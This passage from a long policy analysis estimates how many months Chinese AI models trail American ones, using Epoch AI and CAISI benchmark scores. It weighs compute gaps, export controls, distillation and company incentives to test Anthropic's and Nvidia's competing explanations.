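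Distillation weakens both sides' explanations. It lets a lab improve its models without more chips, so compute alone cannot account for the size of the lead. The more Chinese labs have relied on it, the less of their apparent efficiency comes from the researchers whom Huang calls China's fundamental advantage.

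## How far behind Chinese models are, and what each side predicted

AI tests produce scores, so anyone who says that Chinese models are seven months behind has converted a gap in scores into a gap in time. For Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced on 16 July 2026, the estimated lag ranges from zero to more than seven months, depending on the test.

### Turning scores into months

Most estimates start from benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. An analyst finds the first American model that matched a Chinese model's score and counts the months between their releases. This is the backward-looking gap described earlier.

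A single benchmark can't measure the gap for long, because models soon solve nearly all of its tasks. Epoch AI therefore combines many benchmarks in its Epoch Capabilities Index. It uses the same results to estimate how hard each benchmark is and how capable each model is, so analysts can compare models tested on different benchmarks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130 on the index, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150.

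Epoch AI found that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Kimi K3 scored 157.33, which was 5.15 points below the 162.48 of the best American model at the time, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. At 14 points a year, that gap equals 4.4 months of progress. K3's score also falls between those of two OpenAI models released on 5 February and 5 March, which puts K3 4.4 to 5.3 months behind by release date. scaling01 got the same range from preliminary data.

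Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval for K3 runs from 154.7 to 159.7, equivalent to about two months in either direction. A one-month difference between estimates is therefore within the margin of error.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which belongs to the Commerce Department's standards agency, makes its own estimates. If θ is a model's ability and δ is a task's difficulty, CAISI assumes that the model solves the task with probability

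p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model therefore has a 50% chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI fits θ and δ to the results, weighting each field it tests equally.

In May CAISI (2026) reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April, was about as capable as GPT-5, which was eight months older. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's newest model, GPT-5.5, scored 1,260 on a scale where every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5's odds were therefore about 12 times as high, so it should solve about 93% of the tasks that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving.

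Epoch AI's scores put V4 Pro about nine months behind, close to CAISI's estimate of eight. But Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released four days earlier, scored higher on Epoch AI's index and was only six months behind. CAISI called V4 Pro the best Chinese model it had evaluated, so there could be better ones it hadn't evaluated. Its estimate is probably right for DeepSeek but too long for China's best model.

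In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) compared another Chinese model, released in June, with American ones. GLM-5.2 was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older. In cybersecurity it matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

### Why the methods disagree

Developers can train models on tasks similar to those in public benchmarks, and the test questions themselves sometimes end up in the training data. CAISI therefore keeps some tests unpublished. In one of these, PortBench, a model has to rewrite a program in a different programming language. On a well-known public coding benchmark, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and Opus 4.6 scored 79%. On PortBench, they scored 42% and 60%. The gap may be wider on PortBench partly because rewriting a whole program is a different skill from fixing a fault in one.

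V4 Pro would have been only two months behind, instead of eight, on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose. CAISI is part of a government with a stake in the answer, but it committed to its list of tests before it had the results. Clark (2026), who also has a stake as a co-founder of Anthropic, praised K3's "exceptionally strong scores" in *Import AI 465* but noticed "some brittleness".

The estimated lag depends as much on the mix of tasks as on the secrecy. K3 had no lag at building the visible parts of websites, where it beat Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). scaling01 calculated a lag of 1.2 to 1.6 months on the index of Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models. Agent tasks and short programming problems make up 58% of that index. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, K3 was still behind a seven-month-old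 OpenAI model.

K3 also lags in cybersecurity, where British and American government testers found it "significantly below" the latest frontier models (UK AISI and CAISI, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* connects this result with the White House science adviser's accusation that Moonshot distilled an Anthropic model. Distillation might produce a model that is strong in some fields and weak in others, but so might a decision to concentrate on coding.

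News reports often give the gap as a percentage, which makes it look smaller:

- In April, Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026) reported Stanford University's figure of 2.7%.
- In July, *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported that Bloomberg Intelligence's figure had fallen from 9% in May to 6% in June.
- In October, the state newspaper's article *China narrowing AI gap with US* (China Daily, 2026) put the gap at about 3%.

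A gap in percentage points doesn't measure how far behind a model is in time, and it shrinks as models approach the maximum score, whether or not the weaker model is catching up. GPT-5.5 beat V4 Pro by an average of 2 percentage points on CAISI's three mathematics tests and by 34 on PortBench.

Published estimates also leave out models that American companies have built but not released. Anthropic's staff had access to Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. scaling01 estimates that the model would score 161 on Epoch AI's index, a level that no publicly released model reached until 23 April. Counting from internal use would therefore add two months to the lag of a Chinese model at that level. This matters most to people who worry about AI speeding up AI research, because a lab can use a model for research before selling it.

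The gap is smaller between models of similar price. CAISI looked for an American model about as good and as cheap as V4 Pro, and found only GPT-5.4 mini. V4 Pro was cheaper to use on five of seven benchmarks. The two models have almost identical scores on Epoch AI's index, and GPT-5.4 mini came out just over five weeks earlier, so that was the lag for a customer on that budget. scaling01 argues, however, that the gap at equal compute is wider than it looks, because K3 is very large and reasons less efficiently than American models.

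### The lag from early 2025 to late 2026

The table applies the date-matching method to Epoch AI's scores and interpolates between American releases. Each model listed was the best Chinese model when it came out.

| Chinese model | Release | Score | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 139.7 | 3 months |
| Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking | July 2025 | 144.8 | 4 months |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 146.1 | 7 months |
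| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148.2 | 7 months |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 151.0 | 6 months |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157.3 | 5 months |

The lag grew during 2025 and shrank somewhat in the first half of 2026. Each score is uncertain by about two months, so the growth is fairly clear but the later shrinkage is less so. R1 was unusually close, probably because reasoning models were still new.

Epoch AI found that Chinese models have lagged American ones by 4 to 14 months since 2023. Its minimum is higher than the three months in the table, probably because it counted back to the last American model that R1 had beaten, which was four months old. In a separate comparison, Epoch AI found that open-weight models, the best of which are Chinese, have been an average of four months and 8 points behind closed ones since January 2026. At 14 points a year, 8 points would be seven months, but American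 scores were rising at about 18 points a year in that period, which explains part of the difference.

Britain's AI Security Institute also found that the lag had shrunk. It put open-weight models four to seven months behind in cybersecurity, down from six to ten months in 2025.

In the month after K3 came out, Alibaba released Qwen 3.8 Max and DeepSeek updated V4 Pro. They scored 156.4 and 155.2, six and eight months behind American models, so K3 remained China's best model. But K3 falls further behind every month. American models passed its score in February, so by December 2026 it was more than nine months behind. China's lag at the end of the year depends on K3's successors.

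Later estimates differ widely. Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026) summarises a report in which the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, put China 3 to 12 months behind and catching up fast. In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag could reach nine months, citing the export controls and a crackdown on distillation. That figure does not come from measuring a new model.

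### Amodei's forecasts

In January 2025 Amodei guessed that the major American companies had two to three times as many chips as DeepSeek. He predicted in a footnote that the export controls would make this gap "grow greatly" once companies built their next clusters.

DeepSeek has not published a count of its chips, so outsiders can't check the exact comparison, but the national figures suggest he was right about the size of the gap. Nvidia alone was due to make the equivalent of 23 million H100s in 2026, while SemiAnalysis's estimate of restricted chips in China and Huawei's output for the year add up to about two million. His explanation is harder to confirm, because Chinese start-ups were also short of money.

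This success does not favour his theory over Huang's, since Huang also says that the United States has far more compute. The theories differ on how the compute gap affects the lag. By the earlier formula, if effective compute grows sixteenfold a year, a compute gap that grew from 2.5-fold to tenfold would add six months to the lag. In Epoch AI's scores, the lag grew by about two months between R1 and K3. Measured from Amodei's estimate, which put DeepSeek's V3 level with American models 7 to 10 months older, the lag has shrunk. Either way, it did not grow by the six months expected from compute alone.

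Amodei told ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast, in February 2025 that three to five American companies and one Chinese company could make models at or near the frontier. He said the Chinese company would need many more chips to keep doing so. By August 2026, the Chinese companies Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek all had models within about 7 points of the best American one. Amodei can say that this increase in Chinese competitors fits his forecast, because Chinese companies did get more chips by smuggling and renting them.

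His boldest forecast was that very powerful AI would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027, and that China's supply of chips would determine whether the world was unipolar or bipolar. The forecast period runs through the end of 2027. So far, China is between the two "starkly different worlds" he described. China seems to have about two million chips, but many companies share them. If Chinese models were still five months behind when the first such AI appeared, only American companies would have AI that powerful for about five months. The unipolar world would last longer only if they used that time to extend their lead.

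### Huang's forecasts

Huang predicted in November 2025 that China was "going to win the AI race," but he gave no date, didn't define winning, and withdrew most of the claim within hours, so the prediction can't be scored fairly.

His estimate in December 2025 that American models were about six months ahead has held up better. Chinese models lagged by about seven months in Epoch AI's scores at the time, and by five to seven months during the first half of 2026. Anthropic's estimate was much the same, so the scores don't show which of them predicted better.

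China has caught up on some tasks. In June GLM-5.2 reached the top of a global ranking for coding by agents, and a month later K3 led in website design. But no Chinese model had reached first place on Epoch AI's index by September 2026. scaling01's trend lines cross in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index but never cross on Epoch AI's, so each side could cite a different index next year as evidence that it was right.

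In April 2026, Huang claimed that China had plenty of compute. If compute was the only obstacle to a Chinese equivalent of Mythos Preview, his claim implied that one would appear fairly soon, but none had by July. On a test of turning known browser flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.2 earned 21% of the available marks and Mythos Preview earned 57%. K3 also had weak results in cybersecurity. This suggests that Chinese models are still behind, but Huang can still argue that Chinese labs lack Anthropic's methods rather than its chips.

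### What the November rule should change

The two sides can make different predictions about the rule on remote access before its effect is known. Neither has published a forecast of how many months the rule will add to or subtract from Chinese models' lag. The table gives a forecast for each explanation, inferred from a current lag of about six months and the formula used earlier.

| Explanation | Lag of new Chinese models in late 2027 | China's compute relative to America's |
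|---|---|---|
| Compute decides the lead (Anthropic) | 7.5 to 9 months, or about 12 if Chinese compute stops growing | Falls |
| China already has enough compute (Huang) | 6 months or less | Falls, with little effect |
| Chinese companies find workarounds (Altman) | About 6 months | Hardly changes |
| Chinese labs depend on copying | Grows only if American labs stop distillation | Makes little difference |

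Anthropic's lower figures assume that Chinese companies lose the roughly 30% of their compute that they rent abroad. Its own forecast of a 12-to-24-month lead in 2028 also assumes an end to distillation.

The difference between six months and 7.5 is smaller than the uncertainty in a single model's score, so we could detect it only by averaging over several models. A lag of 12 months would be obvious. The result will also take time, because the grace period for existing data centres lasts until 17 February 2027 and a large training run takes perhaps three months. Models released before mid-2027 will therefore get much of their quality from compute that predates the rule.

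scaling01's forecast from July 2026 is a useful baseline, because he made it before the rule. If Chinese progress continued on trend, he calculated, a Chinese model would match his estimate for Mythos Preview around 7 March 2027, with a 90% range from late December 2026 to mid-June. A Chinese model with a score of 161 in early spring would mean that the rule had not slowed progress yet. If none had appeared by July, Chinese labs would be behind their old trend.

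How far behind a lab is depends on how often it releases models as well as how they score, and Moonshot has warned of longer waits between its models. A lab that is five months behind on release day is 11 months behind just before its next model if it releases every six months, and 17 months behind if it releases once a year. If each new model is still five months behind at release, moving from six-month to yearly releases raises the lab's average lag from 8 months to 11, but measuring only on release days would show no change.

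If American labs also succeed in stopping distillation, a longer lag could have either cause. Comparing Chinese companies with each other would help tell them apart. Start-ups rent more of their compute than Alibaba does, so the rule should hurt them more. Z.ai is a better test than Moonshot, because Anthropic's February accusation of distillation named Moonshot but not Z.ai. In August, Alibaba's best model was about 4 points ahead of Z.ai's, or three to four months. If compute is what limits Chinese labs, that gap should grow during 2027. If Z.ai keeps pace while renting much less compute, Huang's explanation will look considerably stronger.

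## How much of the lead compute explains and how much know-how does

Few models trained under the November rule will appear before mid-2027. Until then, estimates of how much of the American lead comes from compute have to rely on existing models. A good first step is to test whether the compute gap is large enough to explain the lag.

### How large the compute gap is

Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71%, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. These five American companies therefore owned about 14 times as much compute as all Chinese companies combined.

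The Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips and chips rented abroad. It is equivalent to about a million H100s, since Epoch AI says that Google's five million are roughly a quarter of the world's total. Almost a year later, SemiAnalysis estimated that there were about a million restricted chips in China. Adding those chips would double the Chinese total and reduce the ratio to 7 to 1.

Other recent estimates are similar. Avi Parrack of the research organisation Forethought puts the American advantage at 9 to 1 in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026). The writer Dan Wang puts it at roughly 7 to 1 in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. But ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* stresses how widely such estimates vary, and argues that Washington can't know how China uses compute unless cloud companies have to identify their customers.

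National totals also include a lot of compute that never trains a leading model. Most AI compute probably doesn't go to the frontier labs, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute*. Parrack estimates that a leading American lab has only about 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart. But Lin Junyang, the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said at a Tsinghua University conference that American labs had 10 to 100 times as much as Chinese ones, according to eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*.

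Both figures for individual labs are doubtful. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025, more than all Chinese companies owned. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit* cites a similar estimate, that OpenAI has about as much compute as the entire Chinese AI industry. If Parrack's ratio had applied then, OpenAI's Chinese counterpart would have had the equivalent of about 500,000 H100s, half of what all Chinese companies owned. That seems high unless the lab also used many rented or smuggled chips. Lin's range may be too wide. He leads one team in a company that also rents out compute, and he may have compared his team's share with all of an American lab's compute.

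### What a seven-month lag implies

The lag formula also works backwards, turning a lag in months into a gap in effective compute:

E leader / E follower = g^(lag / 12)

Epoch AI puts the average lag at seven months, which implies a gap in effective compute of about 2.2 times if effective compute grows fourfold a year (g = 4) and about 5 times if it grows sixteenfold (g = 16). Epoch AI measures the lag back along the American frontier, so g is the American growth rate.

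OpenAI's effective compute probably grew closer to sixteenfold than fourfold a year. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI quadrupled its compute in both 2024 and 2025, and if its methods also improved fourfold a year, the combined growth was sixteenfold a year. However, OpenAI spent about half of its 2025 compute on serving users, a larger share than in 2024, so its compute for research and training grew more slowly than the total.

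Methods may also have improved more than fourfold a year. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho reviewed the published estimates, which ranged from about 1.1 to 300 times a year. His best guess is 10, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. If methods improve tenfold a year and compute grows fourfold, g is 40 and a seven-month lag corresponds to an 8.6-fold gap.

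The table shows how efficient Chinese developers would have to be, relative to American ones, for each compute gap to produce a seven-month lag. A number above 1 means that Chinese developers would have to get more from each chip than American developers do.

| Estimate of the compute gap | Gap | Chinese efficiency if g = 4 | If g = 16 | If g = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrack, leading labs | 3.5 times | 1.6 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
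| Dan Wang, countries | 7 times | 3.1 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| Parrack, countries | 9 times | 4.0 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| Epoch AI, chips owned | 14 times | 6.2 | 2.8 | 1.6 |
| Lin, labs | 10 to 100 times | 4.5 to 45 | 2 to 20 | 1.2 to 12 |

With a g of 16, Parrack's two estimates lead to opposite conclusions about which country's developers are more efficient. Comparing the countries makes Chinese developers look 1.8 times as efficient as American ones. Comparing leading labs makes the American developers look about 1.4 times as efficient, and the compute gap then accounts for about 5.4 months of the seven-month lag. The lab comparison is better in principle, but it depends on a less reliable number. With a g of 40, the national compute gap of 9 to 1 explains the whole lag even if methods are equal.

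The short lag is therefore weak evidence of superior Chinese methods. If the compute gap really is too large for the lag, there are several possible explanations:

- Chinese labs use smuggled and rented chips that the estimates miss.
- They learn from American models and published research.
- American companies spread their compute over more competing labs and far more users. OpenAI alone serves about a billion people.
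- Chinese tests and public benchmarks flatter Chinese models, so the true lag is longer than seven months.
- Chinese researchers have found more efficient methods.

Chan (2026) gives several examples of efficient Chinese methods. DeepSeek's sparse attention reduces the computation and memory a model needs to take earlier text into account, and Moonshot has developed another design for the same purpose. Alibaba has pushed hard to store models' parameters in four bits each. These methods mostly make models cheaper to run, so they should help Chinese companies more with serving customers than with training better models. They do save some training compute, because a model generates a great deal of text when companies train it on problems.

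Chinese labs have also published many of their methods, so American labs can use them. As Epoch AI points out, such methods narrow the gap only if they help a lab with few chips more than one with many.

### What made existing models better

A compute gap may be large enough to explain the lag without being its cause. Several studies have tried to measure how much of language models' improvement came from compute and how much came from better methods.

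*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Ho and colleagues, was the standard early estimate. It found that better methods had made language models about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, a gain of 2.8 times a year. Ho and colleagues assumed that the gains were the same at every scale, because changes in how performance grows with compute seemed negligible in their data. The economist Parker Whitfill objected that they had also treated all labs' methods as equally good at any given time. Epoch AI reports that correcting for this could divide the growth rate by as much as nine. Ho called the objection a potentially devastating rebuttal to his own paper.

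#### Gains that grow with compute

Hans Gundlach and colleagues looked for the source of the 22,000-fold gain in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They trained small transformers, removed one improvement at a time and measured how much more compute the models needed to perform equally well. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The full set, including the switch from the older LSTM design to transformers, reduced it by a factor of 7.9, compared with the 21.7 predicted by multiplying the separate gains.

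They then trained transformers and LSTMs at different sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew as performance rose, reaching 29 times at the higher of the two levels they compared. Extrapolating to the compute of notable models in 2023, they accounted for a total gain of 3,360 times. The switch to transformers contributed 352 times, and a better balance between model size and training data 3.7 times. Both gains depend on scale, and together they make up 88% of the total when measured in logarithms.

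Cunningham and colleagues consider the evidence for scale dependence conclusive. Ho is more cautious because the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude. The largest transformer in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters, while leading models have hundreds of billions or more. Gundlach and colleagues also relied on other people's estimates for data and several other improvements, and they did not cover reinforcement learning or anything invented after 2023.

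Scale dependence supports Anthropic's view of compute, but it explains less of the American lead than it might seem to. If an American lab has ten times as much compute as a Chinese one, it gains more from using transformers instead of LSTMs, but both labs use transformers, so the difference between them is still the tenfold gap in compute. Gundlach and colleagues show how much the baseline matters with a series of increasingly large modern transformers. The efficiency of the series grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs and not at all relative to ordinary transformers.

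The finding matters more for new methods. If a method is useful only at large scale, it will look unimpressive in a small experiment, and a lab with few chips may discard it. This partly supports Anthropic's claim that compute produces know-how.

Parrack roughly estimates that 3.5 times as much compute might make a lab's research about 1.9 times as fast. If an American lab improves its methods fourfold a year, a Chinese lab working alone at the slower speed would improve its own about twofold. That difference would have added about four months to the lag between January 2025 and July 2026 if g was 16, but the lag in Epoch AI's scores grew by about two months. Either the effect was weaker than Parrack estimates, or Chinese labs copied many of the methods they did not discover. His estimate describes a time when AI does much of the research, so it may be too high for 2025.

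#### The search for a secret sauce

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, came closer to comparing developers. They collected the training compute and test scores of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. The test was MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in many subjects. They explained each model's score with four components:

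log-odds of a correct answer = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period + developer + model

The period term captures methods that spread through the whole field, the developer term captures each developer's own "secret sauce", and the model term captures what remains. Multiplying compute by 10 adds 0.79 to the log-odds, so an advantage of x in any other term is equivalent to multiplying compute by 10^(x/0.79). By this measure, shared progress between early 2023 and late 2024 was equivalent to multiplying compute by 7.5.

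Mertens and colleagues attribute 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier to compute. They compared Meta's Llama 2 70B, the best model in the early part of their data, with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the best in the last part, which used almost 5,000 times as much training compute. The log-odds were 2.5 higher for GPT-4.5. Compute alone would have raised them by 2.9, while shared methods added 0.7 and OpenAI's own advantage over Meta added 0.3. GPT-4.5 was inefficient by OpenAI's standards, which lowered them by 1.3.

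This result is strong evidence that compute moved the frontier, but it doesn't show that compute explains 80% to 90% of the American lead. A 5,000-fold increase in compute can outweigh almost any other factor, whereas the compute gap between leading American and Chinese labs may be less than tenfold. Among all the models from ten major developers, compute explained only 45% of the variation in scores. Compute, date and developer together left 36% of the variation unexplained.

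Those unexplained differences are large. Among models from the same developer, those at the 90th percentile were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th. A seven-month lag implies only a fivefold gap in effective compute, so one unusually good or bad training run could change which country seems to have better methods.

The developer terms also imply that OpenAI was about 10 times as efficient as a small developer, Anthropic 9 times, Alibaba's Qwen team 7 times and DeepSeek 2.3 times. This fits a modest American advantage in know-how, but the estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic are too uncertain to reliably distinguish either company from a small developer.

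Microsoft had one of the highest figures, about 60 times, but did not have the best model. Ho mentions Microsoft's small Phi models to show what a developer can achieve with synthetic data, which other models generate. A developer can therefore score well on secret sauce partly by learning from stronger models, and so could a Chinese lab that distilled American models.

The 80% to 90% may be a high estimate for current models, for two reasons. Mertens and colleagues excluded reasoning models because they had no data on how much compute those models use while answering. When they added ten reasoning models back, progress at the frontier depended less on scale, though compute was still the largest factor. Methods also seemed to matter more in mathematics, where compute explained about three-quarters of frontier performance. Their compute figures for large closed models are outsiders' guesses,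 but leaving those models out did not change the main result.

Mertens and colleagues conclude that no company or country is likely to stay dominant without better access to compute. That supports Anthropic's policy more directly than it supports Anthropic's account of the past.

#### Data as a kind of know-how

Better methods include better data. Dwarkesh Patel and a co-author measured the effects of data and training recipes separately in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Dwarkesh Podcast, September 2026). They took one public training recipe and one public collection of text from each of several years between 2019 and 2025, and trained small models on different combinations. With 10¹⁹ operations, the newest data improved results as much as 12 times the compute would, and the newest recipe improved them as much as 3.7 times the compute would.

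Chinese labs could download all of these recipes and collections, so this part of the progress can't explain an American lead, but private data might. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) lists proprietary data and secret methods among the reasons gains might not spread to the rest of the industry. Ho says that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including the practice environments they use for reinforcement learning. Some of the American lead may therefore come from spending on data rather than chips.

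Patel and his co-author think that careful data selection may matter less for large models, which can learn from almost anything useful. They also argue that better recipes helped mainly by keeping very large training runs from failing, a benefit that experiments with small models would not show.

#### The missing stage

None of these studies measures reinforcement learning well, although Patel and his co-author say many of the gains of the past two years came from it. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the change from conventional to reasoning models was worth as much as ten times the compute used in the earlier stage of training. If American labs had kept that method to themselves, it would have given them a ten-month lead, assuming a g of 16. But DeepSeek and others had reasoning models within months, so OpenAI's advantage did not last.

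Ho also notes that models improved in the year before he wrote without much growth in training compute. He attributes the improvement more to better data than to scale. The best measurements may therefore describe a period when leads depended more on compute than they do now. But compute may have become more important again as labs have expanded reinforcement learning, as Amodei expected.

### What Chinese developers say about chips

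Several Chinese developers have publicly named compute as their main constraint. Allen told senators that in July 2024 DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that bans on advanced chips were the company's problem and that "Money has never been the problem for us." According to Allen, Wang Qi, a vice-president in Tencent's cloud business, said in May 2025 that the most severe problem was a shortage of chips, and that he expected tighter controls to widen the gap in AI adoption between China and the United States in the short term. Lin called computing power the most significant disadvantage of Chinese labs.

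All three executives had reasons to emphasise chips. Complaints about a shortage might persuade Washington to relax the controls, or Beijing to allow more imports. Blaming chips also lets a company explain a weaker model without criticising its own researchers. But Wang was admitting that his employer could not get enough of the computing power it sells. The three also contradicted the Chinese officials who call the controls futile.

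Even an honest executive will notice a shortage of chips more easily than a shortage of know-how. Liang knows how many chips DeepSeek has, but he can't compare its methods with the ones OpenAI hasn't published. His testimony is therefore good evidence that more chips would help DeepSeek, but much weaker evidence that chips explain most of the gap. American labs want more chips too. Anthropic used the equivalent of about 1.2 million H100s at the end of 2025 and has since been trying to get more.

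Liang's remark about money probably doesn't apply to start-ups, which are short of capital as well as chips. Even Alibaba planned to invest only about $53 billion in AI over three years, according to Chan, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. But the chip shortage may partly explain the low spending.

Liang's claims about chip quality are more useful because outsiders can check them. He said Chinese companies needed two to four times as much computing power to get the same results, because they had to train large models on the H800 instead of the H100. If a Chinese lab's chips do only half as much useful work as its American rival's for the same rated compute, Parrack's gap of 3.5 becomes 7. With a g of 16, the Chinese lab would then be 1.4 times as efficient as the American one, instead of the other way round.

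Liang has also estimated that four of Huawei's Ascend chips do the work of one Nvidia B300. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* compared this estimate with test results and found it broadly reasonable for inference, where one B300 could replace three to five Ascends. That ratio is smaller than the nearly sevenfold gap in processing power between the B300 and Huawei's 950DT, so rated compute can understate as well as overstate what Chinese labs can do.

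Researchers' career choices are harder to dismiss as lobbying. Dan Wang writes that many Chinese researchers come to the United States for higher salaries, talented colleagues and access to much more compute. If he is right, American labs gained some of their know-how partly because they had more compute. A comparison of labs' methods would count these researchers' work as know-how, even though the labs might not have been able to hire them without the chips.

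### Companies with many chips and no lead

Owning a lot of chips is not enough to build the best model. Microsoft and Amazon each own more compute than all Chinese companies together, by Epoch AI's count, but neither has built the leading model. They rent much of their compute to others, including OpenAI and Anthropic, so their example doesn't show what they could have done if they had kept the chips for their own models.

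Meta is a better test because it has tried hard to build leading models. Epoch AI estimates that Meta's AI lab used the equivalent of about one million H100s at the end of 2025, 16% less than Anthropic, though the uncertainty in both figures is larger than the difference. With a g of 16, that gap would explain a lead of less than a month. Yet Anthropic had the best public model on Epoch AI's index in July 2026, and according to Chan, Alibaba's Qwen had by then replaced Meta's Llama as the most popular open models. Popularity also depends on licences and on how often a company releases models, but Meta clearly did not lose to Alibaba for lack of chips.

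Anthropic did better than its compute would predict. At the end of 2025 it used about two-thirds as much compute as OpenAI, which would put it a month and a half behind if their methods were equally good, but seven months later it was ahead. This may be partly because OpenAI had many more users to serve, so the two companies may have had similar amounts of compute left for research.

SpaceX's AI division, which develops Grok, had the equivalent of 615,000 H100s, about half as many as Anthropic had. SpaceX has since expanded its data centres quickly, but it now rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google. A company has less reason to supply its rivals if it can turn its own chips into an equally good model. SpaceX may also have wanted the income, or had more capacity than its researchers could use at the time.

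Something similar has happened within China. Moonshot depends heavily on rented chips, while Alibaba owns large data centres and rents out compute. Still, Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored slightly higher on Epoch AI's index than the model Alibaba released a month later. The difference of less than one point is well within the margin of error, but Alibaba's model should have been clearly ahead if compute determined performance.

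These comparisons suggest that know-how can make up for a compute gap of perhaps 1.5 or 2 times, but they are much weaker evidence about larger gaps. All five American labs in Epoch AI's estimates had the equivalent of at least 600,000 H100s, and the largest had less than three times as much compute as the smallest. None of these cases shows a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute taking the lead.

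## What each company stands to gain, and how much that discounts its claims

Outsiders can't measure much of what would settle the dispute, so they partly have to take the companies' word. Anthropic and OpenAI know which of their methods worked and how much compute they used, and Nvidia knows how many chips it has sold. But all three profit if Washington believes them. Nvidia could sell more chips, and Anthropic and OpenAI would face weaker Chinese competitors.

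### What China is worth to Nvidia

Nvidia's annual reports give the following figures for sales that it billed to mainland China and Hong Kong.

| Fiscal year ending in January | Revenue from China | Share of Nvidia's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $7.1 billion | 26% |
| 2023 | $5.8 billion | 21% |
| 2024 | $10.3 billion | 17% |
| 2025 | $17.1 billion | 13% |

Nvidia's sales in China more than doubled over the period, but its sales elsewhere grew much faster. In April 2025 the US government began requiring a licence to export the H20 to China. Nvidia could hardly sell that chip anywhere else, so it took a charge of $4.5 billion for unsold stock and purchase commitments. It also said it had been unable to ship another $2.5 billion of H20s that quarter and would lose about $8 billion of sales in the next.

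Nvidia has since grown so much that these sums look small. For the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, it reported revenue of $115.8 billion and net income of $65.3 billion. At that quarter's rate, it makes $4.5 billion in operating income in less than six days. Its revenue beat the August forecast of $108 billion, which included no sales of data-centre chips to China. The forecast for the following quarter is $130 billion and again includes no such sales, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

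China could still be worth a lot to Nvidia. If Nvidia meets its forecast, its revenue for the fiscal year will be about $424 billion. Winning half of what Huang called a $50 billion Chinese market would add $25 billion a year, or about 6%, and most companies would resist giving up that much.

In the short run, though, Nvidia might gain much less. In results Nvidia (2025) published last November, Huang said "cloud GPUs are sold out". If Nvidia can sell every chip it makes, a chip sold to China is often one that an American customer would have bought. The US government also takes 25% of the revenue from a licensed H200. Nvidia probably has more to gain in the long run. Its annual reports have listed Huawei as a competitor since early 2024, and a closed Chinese market gives Huawei room to grow.

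Nvidia also earns money when Chinese companies rent its chips abroad or smugglers buy them, and the table leaves out most of those sales. The suspicious server trade that SemiAnalysis found for 2026 equals less than 3% of Nvidia's revenue. A trade of that size gives Nvidia some reason to prefer loose enforcement, but not much compared with the legal risk.

### What Anthropic gains from weaker Chinese competitors

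Anthropic's revenue was $4.6 billion in 2025 and $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to 虎嗅网's *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026), a Chinese report on Anthropic's October share prospectus. The company needs that growth to continue to meet its compute spending commitments, which Tencent News' *硅谷最牛兄妹档还在讲着最昂贵的故事* (2026) puts at $518 billion, more than 110 times its 2025 revenue. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, counts roughly $800 billion.

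Cheap models threaten that growth. Tencent News reports that many of Anthropic's large customers have no long-term contract and that the price businesses actually pay fell from $1.15 per million tokens in March to $0.68. OpenAI caused some of that drop by halving its price with GPT-6. But on 18 September Moonshot's Kimi K3 also went on sale through Amazon's cloud, where many companies buy Claude and can now switch to K3 without opening a new account.

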